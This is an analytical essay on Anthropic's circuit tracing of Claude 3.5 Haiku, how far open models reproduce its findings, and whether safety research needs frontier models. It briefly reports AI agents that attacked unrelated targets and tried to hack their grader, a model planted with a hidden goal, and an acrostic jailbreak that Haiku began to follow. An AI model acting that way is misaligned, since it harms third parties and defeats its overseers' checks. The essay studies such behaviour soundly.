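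An open-weight model would have been more convenient than Haiku in at least one way. In 2024, Google DeepMind had released per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B as part of a project called Gemma Scope. A team that only wanted attribution graphs quickly could have used those and skipped training its own, the most expensive step. But Anthropic wanted to demonstrate cross-layer transcoders, and Gemma 2 2B was a much weaker model than Haiku.

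Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive for choosing Haiku. If the graphs had exposed a fault in it, Anthropic could have used the finding to improve its own product, whereas a fault in Gemma would have been Google's to fix. Ameisen's remark about "the models that we care about" fits this motive but doesn't establish it.

### What outsiders could not rerun

Anyone can view the Haiku graphs that Anthropic published, including on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models. But the site's graph-making tool could make new graphs only for Gemma 2 2B when Lin (2025) announced it that June in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. Making a graph for Haiku requires the model's parameters and its transcoder, and Anthropic has released neither. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What's the plan?* that the Haiku findings on poetry "cannot be independently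 reproduced".

The published account of the poetry experiment also omits the strength of the interventions and the probabilities before them, as Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?*. Someone repeating the experiment would want both. In Jacopin's own experiments on open models, the best strength varied by a factor of 25. Replacing one injected feature with another in the same model raised the largest effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times, though the injected word still had a probability of only 0.9%. Outsiders can't check how sensitive the Haiku experiment was to the choice of feature.

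Open experiments also make mistakes easier to find. Jacopin reports that the code behind one of his earlier studies read activity from the wrong point in the model, so it showed rhyme features as active at a position where the correct reading was exactly zero. Only people inside Anthropic can check whether the Haiku work contains a similar error.

Anthropic helped others use the method. The methods paper estimated the cost of training transcoders for two Gemma 2 models. On 29 May 2025, two months after the papers, Anthropic released tools for tracing open-weight models and demonstrated them on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Two members of its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the tracing library, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. By mid-June, according to Lin, Neuronpedia users had made almost 5,000 graphs.

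*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes the library in more detail. The library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work on feature circuits had stopped at 2 billion. It does this partly by leaving most of the transcoder's parameters on disk until it needs them. It doesn't train transcoders, so users have to find released ones or train their own. In November 2025, per-layer transcoders were available for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders were available only for those Gemma and Llama models.

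Outsiders could therefore repeat the method but not the original experiments. This matters less if a small open model shows the same mechanism as Haiku, because people can study the mechanism in that model, and Anthropic could have done so too.

### Findings that small open models share with Haiku

The Dallas example is the easiest to reproduce. Hanna and colleagues traced it in Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features, and found Texas features between Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed those features and boosted the California ones to ten times their normal activity, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

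Gemma's mechanism is much the same as Haiku's, but Gemma gives its answers lower probabilities. Haiku gave each of the two answers a probability of at least 97%. Gemma's lower probabilities before any intervention come from the model, not the transcoder, because Gemma was only answering the prompt at that point.

The result from one prompt could be luck, but later work covered many more. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 questions of this kind for Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini label the features in each graph and group related ones. It found a group for the middle step in 97 of the graphs. The researchers checked the other three by hand. In two, GPT-5 mini had missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph had no features for that step.

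GPT-5 mini was given the question, which might have biased it toward finding the expected step. The interventions help check for this. When Patel and colleagues switched off the middle-step features, the correct answer generally became less likely, and when they doubled the features' activity, it became more likely. These changes are much gentler than those in the original Dallas experiments, so they give better evidence of what the model normally does. On two-step reasoning, the evidence from open-weight models is now broader than the evidence from Haiku.

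Gemma 2 2B also separates meaning from language. Given the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", it normally adds "baloncesto" (basketball) and continues in Spanish. Hanna and colleagues found separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. When they suppressed the Spanish group throughout, the model switched to English and wrote about the Boston Celtics.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* goes further by controlling what the models learned from. Its researchers trained models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, in several proportions. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the five languages. If p(l) is the share of a feature's active text samples that are in language l, the score is:

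H = −[ p(1) · log p(1) + p(2) · log p(2) + … + p(5) · log p(5) ]

They then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A feature active only on Arabic scores 0, and one equally active on all five languages scores 1.

In models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. Haiku shows the same broad pattern. The researchers found it in the small models whether English made up 20%, 90% or none of the training text, and they also found it in Llama 3.2 1B.

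They did not find it in four-layer models, which suggests that a model needs some minimum depth. However, they trained those models on simple children's stories and the larger ones on web text, so depth may not be the only cause. Either way, the limit seems to be the model and not the transcoder. The study doesn't test Anthropic's claim that larger models share more features between languages, but it shows that small models have shared features, so Anthropic didn't need Haiku to find them.

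Training these models and their transcoders took thousands of GPU-hours. That is a lot for a university group, but it gave the researchers control over the training data, which they couldn't have got from Gemma or from Anthropic's published work. They released the models and transcoders afterwards.

In a different kind of test, Goodfire checked whether a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features would recover a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had identified neurons that make years before the starting year less likely and later years more likely.

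The features Goodfire's researchers found matched the task only roughly. Some promoted large numbers and were most active on text that often contained rising sequences of dates or prices. But one of the most influential features mainly promoted numbers above 60, whatever the starting year, and another had an effect only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, and another favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

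The model can't be the problem here, because researchers had already found a cleaner mechanism in it, so the problem must be the transcoder or how Goodfire used it. Goodfire selected features using a single prompt, while the earlier work combined many, and Goodfire also measured each feature's effect in isolation. Either choice could have made the result messier. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the Haiku graphs, which also explain one prompt at a time and which nobody can check against an independent answer.

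### Planning a rhyme in open models

Poetry is a harder test of whether open models would have been good enough. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems, and when they injected a word, the line ended with it in 70% of 25 poems. In the carrot couplet, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected one for "green", at one position at a time. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break.

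In their study of Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, Hanna and Ameisen distinguish two parts of a plan. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that the later word fits. Haiku did both when it wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit".

They gave the models 985 opening lines of couplets on 43 topics. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyming sound and boosted the features for a different sound to seven times their normal activity. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a reasonable rate given that they rhyme properly only about 60% of the time at best. These models therefore also plan ahead, as Haiku does, but more weakly.

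The 14B model mostly does not plan backward. Hanna and Ameisen took the lines it had written while they pushed it towards a new rhyme, removed the last word of each, and asked it to supply that word again under the same intervention. It did no better with these lines than with the original ones. The graphs suggest that this is because the model writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that detect the approaching line ending cause it to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. A few graphs did contain features for a particular coming word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night", which may help it plan a short phrase.

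It is hard to tell from this study alone whether the models or the transcoders explain the missing planning. On easier tasks, the models are clearly the cause. Those with fewer than 14 billion parameters can work out that one dog is left but still write "there are 1 dog", a mistake that is visible without any transcoder. The 4B and 8B models also have features for the planned word in the "accountant" task, and boosting these features to five times their usual activity made the models choose "an" much more often, so they seem to have the right mechanism but use it too little. For couplets, though, the automatic search missed many rhyme features, and a per-layer transcoder may not have learned others.

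Maar and colleagues avoided this problem by not using transcoders. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they took a model's average activity on lines with the new rhyme, subtracted its average activity on lines with the old one, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result at a single token while the model processed the first line.

Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. This is weaker evidence of planning than it sounds, because the model may simply behave as if the line had ended in a different word. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have put any rhyme information there. The effect at the line break was strong only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of it in the four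 couplets that Maar and colleagues examined.

*Where's the Plan?* reaches a similar result with larger models. Its probes had shown that the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models all carry information about the coming rhyme at the line break. To find out whether the models use it, the researchers replaced the activity there with activity from the same model on a couplet with another rhyme. Jacopin later did the same with Gemma 2 2B. The table sets their results beside Haiku's:

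| Model | Change made at the line break | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for another word injected | 70% of poems end in that word | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | Activity replaced at the most effective layer | 63% of lines take the other rhyme | *Where's the Plan?* |
| Qwen-3 32B | Activity replaced at each layer in turn | Almost none do | *Where's the Plan?* |
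| Llama 3.1 70B | Activity replaced at each layer in turn | Almost none do | *Where's the Plan?* |
| Gemma 2 2B | Activity replaced at every layer at once | 0.9% do, against 0.3% with no change | Jacopin |

The percentages come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. The Gemma 3 27B figure rests on only five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. Still, the difference between that model and Llama 3.1 70B is too large to be a measurement artifact. Llama is more than twice the size, and probes can read the coming rhyme at its line break, but it still uses the last word of the first line instead. Size is evidently not enough for this kind of planning, and model family matters a great deal.

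Gemma 3 27B is the closest match to Haiku so far. Around its 30th layer, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break, and five attention heads are mostly responsible for moving it. But this experiment transferred a rhyming sound and didn't show that Gemma had chosen a particular word, as Haiku had chosen "rabbit".

The open studies disagree about backward planning. Like Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of each second line, but they also removed the first line, so the model no longer knew that it was completing a rhyme. All 23 models still supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under the intervention led them towards the new rhyme in the same way. The wording of the second line must therefore have favoured that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen let the model see the first line and kept pushing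 it towards the new rhyme, which may have hidden a modest effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues' test seems better at detecting weak backward planning, while Hanna and Ameisen's result makes it unlikely that the Qwen models do much of it.

Jacopin made the most direct attempt to repeat the Haiku experiment, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two small Qwen-3 models with six open cross-layer transcoders. As in Haiku, suppressing features for one rhyme and injecting a feature for another had an effect at a single position. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, immediately before the model had to produce the rhyming word, rather than where it was in Haiku. The effect was strong enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

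Jacopin then had the models write a whole line after an intervention at the line break. On Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the ending hardly changed. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and keeps the original rhyme. Across all 8,640 lines in the experiment, he found no sign that the intervention had redirected the rhyme.

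The transcoders could have caused this failure. Jacopin chose features by the words they make more likely, not by finding them in an attribution graph, as Anthropic did. Such features tend to act on the next word. The features he tried to suppress were also inactive at the position where the intervention worked, so he wasn't removing an existing plan.

His last experiment, the one in the table, removes most of this doubt. He took pairs of poems identical except for the last word of the third line and, without a transcoder, copied the model's whole state at the line break from one to the other. The fourth line kept its original rhyme, so the limit in Gemma 2 2B is apparently the model itself. He couldn't run this test on Llama 3.2 1B because it rhymed too rarely for a change to be noticeable.

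The poetry result needed a more capable model than the Dallas result did, or at least a particular kind of model. Small open models do not reproduce it, the Qwen models reproduce part of it, and two Gemma models come close.

### How far open tracing has reached

In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen described their work on Qwen-3 14B as the largest study of feature circuits in open models to date. They also tested the 32B version's answers but didn't trace it, because they had no transcoders for models above 14 billion parameters. Tracing is no longer very expensive. All their experiments take about a day on one Nvidia H200 GPU. The main obstacle to open research is the shortage of transcoders for large models, which cost money to train.

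This shortage matters most for the findings about safety. Hanna and colleagues noted in November 2025 that nobody had used circuits to systematically study refusals, jailbreaks or misleading written reasoning. Open work on refusal had mostly relied on simpler methods. Hanna and Ameisen add that they couldn't study how a model works backwards from a user's hint, as Haiku did, because Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with tasks that complex. A more capable open model might show the behaviour, but nobody can trace it with this method until the model has transcoders.

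It is fairer to judge Anthropic's choice by the open models available at the time. The Qwen-3 family didn't exist when the Haiku papers came out, and Google released Gemma 3 that same month. Gemma 2 9B was available, and it is one of the two models in which Maar and colleagues later found a strong effect at the line break. The team might have found evidence of rhyme planning in Gemma 2 9B for a small fraction of what it spent on Haiku. But nobody knew this in 2024, and a team looking for interesting behaviour had good reason to choose the more capable model.

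Anthropic could also have used both Haiku and an open-weight model. By its estimate of the computing needed, a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would have cost about $12,000 at $3 per H100-hour. It could have published that transcoder alongside the Haiku studies and repeated a few of the experiments on it. Outsiders could then have rerun Anthropic's work on a reasonably capable model from the start. Instead, the first cross-layer transcoders outsiders had were for models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, where the poetry result doesn't seem to hold.

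## Whether the choice supports the claim that safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic has long argued that it has to build frontier models to do important safety research. Circuit tracing fits that argument poorly, because Anthropic demonstrated it on its smallest Claude, and outsiders have since repeated parts of the work on models they downloaded for free. But the argument is largely about risks from future systems, so a successful study of a small model can count against only parts of it.

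### How Anthropic makes the claim

The fullest statement is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). A major reason the company exists, it writes there, is that "it's necessary to do safety research on" frontier systems. Anthropic accepts that one could imagine a world where smaller, weaker models were good enough for this, but it doesn't think we live in that world. It expects large models to differ in kind from small ones, sometimes after sudden changes, and it gives four more specific reasons:

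- The most serious safety problems may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
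- If future large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from large models.

Customers use Claude through an API, which takes in text and returns text. Anthropic says in a footnote that this isn't enough for interpretability, finetuning or reinforcement learning, for which "it's necessary to develop AI systems internally". It also admits that safety research that requires large models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

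Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *The Checklist*. He writes that the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology", which it could lose by running short of compute, botching a big training run or missing a major change in methods.

Anthropic also makes this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others pressed on, responsible developers would "lose their ability to do safety research". This is part of its case for dropping its promise to keep its own models' risks acceptably low regardless of what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, identifies the fear of falling behind as the main justification for that change.

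That September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for studying them to justify the delay. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, but called current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into alignment.

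Anthropic doesn't set the argument out as a list of premises, but this is a fair reconstruction:

1. Some properties that matter for safety appear only in the most capable models.
2. Researchers need access to a model's internals to study those properties.
3. People outside the companies that build such models lack that access.
4. Therefore, an organisation focused on safety has to build such models itself.

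The conclusion also depends on the assumption that only a model's developer can access its internals. Other organisations could get access if the developer granted it, a law required it, or someone published the parameters.

### The premises and the Haiku work

The Haiku papers offer little support for the premise that safety-relevant properties appear only in the most capable models. Haiku was not one of the most capable models of March 2025, so none of the findings in it required one. Some findings did require more ability than the smallest open models have, as the rhyming experiments show. But the ability a behaviour requires stays fixed while the best models improve, so a behaviour that only the best models show one year may be common in cheap models two years later.

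This is weak evidence that the premise is false, because the researchers could only trace behaviours that Haiku had. A better example for Amodei's side is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Claude 3.5 Haiku could hardly have done this, so understanding what goes on inside such agents will require studying models of roughly their ability.

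But Anthropic's *Core views* proposes studying dangerous properties before they appear in powerful models, by deliberately training properties such as deception into small models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous". It says Anthropic does not plan to do this with models that could cause serious harm. The Haiku variant with a hidden goal fits this approach well. However, a goal planted by researchers may work differently inside the model from one that arises unplanned, and researchers can find out only by studying the more capable model.

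Circuit tracing fully supports Anthropic's claim that safety research needs internal access to models, since no API customer could have done any of it. However, tracing circuits in the 18-layer model and Gemma 2 2B also required access to their parameters, so the need for access is not a reason to want a frontier model.

In March 2025, outside researchers could not inspect Claude's internals but could inspect those of open-weight models, so the premise that outsiders lack access was only partly true. However, the open-weight models they could most easily trace were less capable.

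### What each finding needed

People who say that research "needed a frontier model" may mean that it needed a very large model, a capable model of any size, a safety-trained assistant, or a frontier company's money and staff. These often go together, but not always. Haiku matched the much larger Claude 3 Opus on many tests, and an assistant can have thorough safety training without being especially capable.

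It is hard to tell whether two of the Haiku case studies support the claim that safety research needs frontier models. In one, Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests. They asked which one other symptom to check for, and Haiku suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the pregnancy and symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. Those features then activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis of bile duct or gallbladder disease.

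This takes some medical knowledge, but it is a textbook case, and a mid-sized open model might manage it. It isn't obvious that finetuning matters either. A model that only continues text could finish the sentence the same way, using the same features.

In the other case, a jailbreak, the user hid a dangerous word in the initials of a harmless phrase, then asked Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spelled. Haiku assembled the word from separate features for its letters, and the graph contained no sign that it had recognised the word before writing it. It then began to comply. Features for harmful requests led it to stop only when it started a new sentence, apparently because breaking off mid-sentence would have been ungrammatical.

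A more capable model might have made this study harder, because it could have recognised the word at once and refused, leaving the researchers with an ordinary refusal to trace.

The table applies the four needs to the main findings. "No" in the last column means that people without a frontier company's resources have made a similar finding, or plausibly could.

| Finding in Haiku | Very large model? | Capable model of any size? | Safety-trained assistant? | Frontier company's money and staff? |
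|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step recall (Dallas to Austin) | No | No | No | No |
| Features shared between languages | No | No | No | No |
| Adding along two paths | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Planning a rhyme | No | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Medical diagnosis | No | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Admitting ignorance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Refusing harmful requests | No | No | Mostly | Probably not |
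| The jailbreak | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| A hidden goal | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Working backwards from a hint | No | Apparently | Unknown | Unknown |

The answers about very large models assume that Haiku, as Anthropic's smallest tier, isn't one.

The unknowns are mostly in the harder behaviours, because the stronger open models lack transcoders. The last column may also understate how much a frontier company's resources mattered. Much of what people know about small open models comes from researchers following up Anthropic's results, and a mechanism is easier to find once somebody has described it.

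### The case against the claim, and some replies

Several facts count against the claim that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic had larger models and good reason to impress people, but it built its main demonstration on its smallest commercial tier and made most of its accuracy measurements on an even smaller model. Within two months, its tools were running on small open models. The basic idea didn't depend on Claude either. Lindsey and colleagues note that earlier work had explored similar attribution methods, and they count their interface for reading the graphs among their most important additions to that work.

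Safety research does seem to benefit from the existence of frontier developers. Haiku was made by one, and the researchers thank the pretraining and finetuning teams who trained it. Open models also depend on big developers. The Gemma graphs that Anthropic released relied on Google's transcoders as well as its model. But this doesn't show that people who care about safety must become frontier developers themselves, since the researchers who used Gemma got what they needed from a company they didn't work for.

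Money makes for a better reply. The project cost millions of dollars, and selling Claude helps to pay for such things.

That is probably why Anthropic did this work first. Still, the sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier model. A government institute or a large charity could have paid for the same work on an open model, training only the transcoder. Few did, so the revenue mattered in practice. But this is a reason to fund interpretability well, and building frontier models is only one way to raise the money.

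Another reply is that somebody has to try a method on production models to show that it transfers. This is persuasive because the reconstruction error nearly doubled between the 18-layer model and Haiku, which nobody could have known from the small model alone. A method that works only on research models is also of little use for auditing products. But Haiku was enough to show this, and a widely used open assistant would have tested most of it too. Testing the method on Claude requires Anthropic's cooperation. That is a good reason for companies to do safety research on the models they sell, or to let outsiders do it, but not a reason to start selling models.

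The reply closest to *Core views* is that failures that appear at larger scale can be found only by studying larger models. Lindsey and colleagues expect the mechanisms in more capable models to become harder to guess in advance, and the error might well keep rising. This reply is probably right, and the later tracing of Claude Opus 4.6 supports it better than the Haiku papers do, since they contain no results on a larger Claude. But it establishes only that someone needs to study the internals of large models. Whether that person has to work for the company that built them depends on who else has access to those internals.

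### What outsiders could download by late 2026

Later model releases have weakened the premise about access more than the others. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October, and its parameters became public in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. In late October, the French company Mistral released the parameters of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion.

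The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines ten tests, including coding, science questions and office work, into a single Intelligence Index. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page gives that model a score of 55. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that this put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that the preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38, behind several Chinese open models.

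| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | October 2024 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Parameters public | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total parameters | Not published | About 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Intelligence Index | No score found on the current version | 38 (preview) | 55 |

There doesn't seem to be a common benchmark with published scores for all three, so the size of the gap is a guess, but its direction is fairly clear. Haiku was roughly level with the best Claude model of March 2024, while Kimi K3.1 Pro competes with the leading models of late 2026.

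The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro is near the frontier but not clearly at it. Some of the evidence comes from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site ITHome. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Kimi scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' tasks turned out, it came first among open models but 13th overall.

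Outsiders can now get the parameters of a model far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model Anthropic used for its circuit tracing work. They still can't get those of the very best models, and they usually can't get the training data.

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" that provides value to researchers and others. But he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and pointed out that nobody can withdraw them after release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that researchers, startups and advocates of open models argue that broad access is essential for scientific progress. It adds that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from people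 who don't share it, though it doesn't make the company's argument wrong.

### Why tracing these models is still expensive

Researchers who have a model's parameters still need the hardware to run it. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to four bits per parameter. Just holding the uncompressed model in memory would take nine machines with eight H100s each.

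The transcoder would be larger still. Take an invented model with a width of 8,000 and 80 layers, and give it the same 30 million features and 16 billion training tokens as Haiku:

parameters ≈ 30 million × 8,000 × (1 + 80/2) ≈ 9.8 trillion

Training this would take around 510,000 H100-hours, or $1.5 million, about four times the illustrative Haiku run. A model this capable probably represents many more concepts than Haiku, and tripling both the features and the training text would raise the cost ninefold, to about $14 million. Storing the activations for the original 16 billion tokens would take roughly 40 petabytes.

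Both open models are also mixtures of experts, which could make tracing harder. Each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 uses 4 of 128 experts plus one that is always on (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). The model takes less compute to run as a result, since only 49 billion of its parameters are active for any token. This doesn't reduce the transcoder's compute in the same way, because the transcoder has to imitate whichever experts the model might use.

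A mixture-of-experts design could also make the graphs less reliable. When researchers suppress a feature in the real model, a later layer might switch to different experts, and its output would then jump in a way that the graph's fixed, linear effects can't represent. Researchers could freeze the choice of experts, as they freeze attention patterns, but the graph would then not explain why the model used those experts.

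Per-layer transcoders would be cheaper. For the invented model, they would have about a twentieth of the parameters for the same number of features, lowering the ideal cost to about $75,000. Real runs are less efficient, and the result would be rougher, but a well-funded university group or charity could consider it. They would first have to do a lot of engineering, because the largest open study of feature circuits as of April 2026 covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many.

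Tracing a model is still much cheaper than building one. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips over roughly two months. That is nearly 6 million chip-hours, more than ten times the 510,000 in the example, and on chips faster than the H100. An organisation that only wanted to study such a model would save most of the money by letting someone else train it.

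Transcoders for a model like Kimi would also allow a better test than Haiku does of the claim that safety research needs frontier models. If Anthropic found a safety problem inside its best model and outside researchers looked for the same mechanism in Kimi but failed to find it, that would be evidence that some research needs the most capable models. If they did find it, an organisation could have done the research without building a frontier model.

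### Getting access without building

Anthropic has begun to offer outsiders another form of access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of an employee. He compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had started working with such evaluators by November.

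If METR can study Claude from the inside, it doesn't have to train a similar model itself. This weakens the argument that safety researchers must build frontier models because they need access to them. The arrangement has limits, since evaluators mainly check a company's practices rather than run a research programme for years. They also depend on the company's goodwill unless a law guarantees their access. Someone still has to build the model they study, although it need not be an organisation founded to work on safety.

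Anthropic also has a reason for building frontier models that doesn't depend on research needs. Amodei argues that a company that builds carefully can publish its safety methods and attract staff who care about them, which pushes its competitors to do the same. He calls this the "Race to the Top." He thinks it works best for the company in the lead, and admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Someone could accept everything the Haiku work suggests about small models and still find this argument convincing.

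Objections to continued building go beyond the research argument. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, not the one or two that Amodei hopes to gain. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

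Lifland's position is compatible with the view that some safety research needs very capable models, because such models now exist. If they are the gold mine that Amodei describes, researchers could spend years studying them during a pause. Amodei gives other reasons for opposing a pause. He considers it infeasible, doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and doesn't want to give up the technology's benefits.
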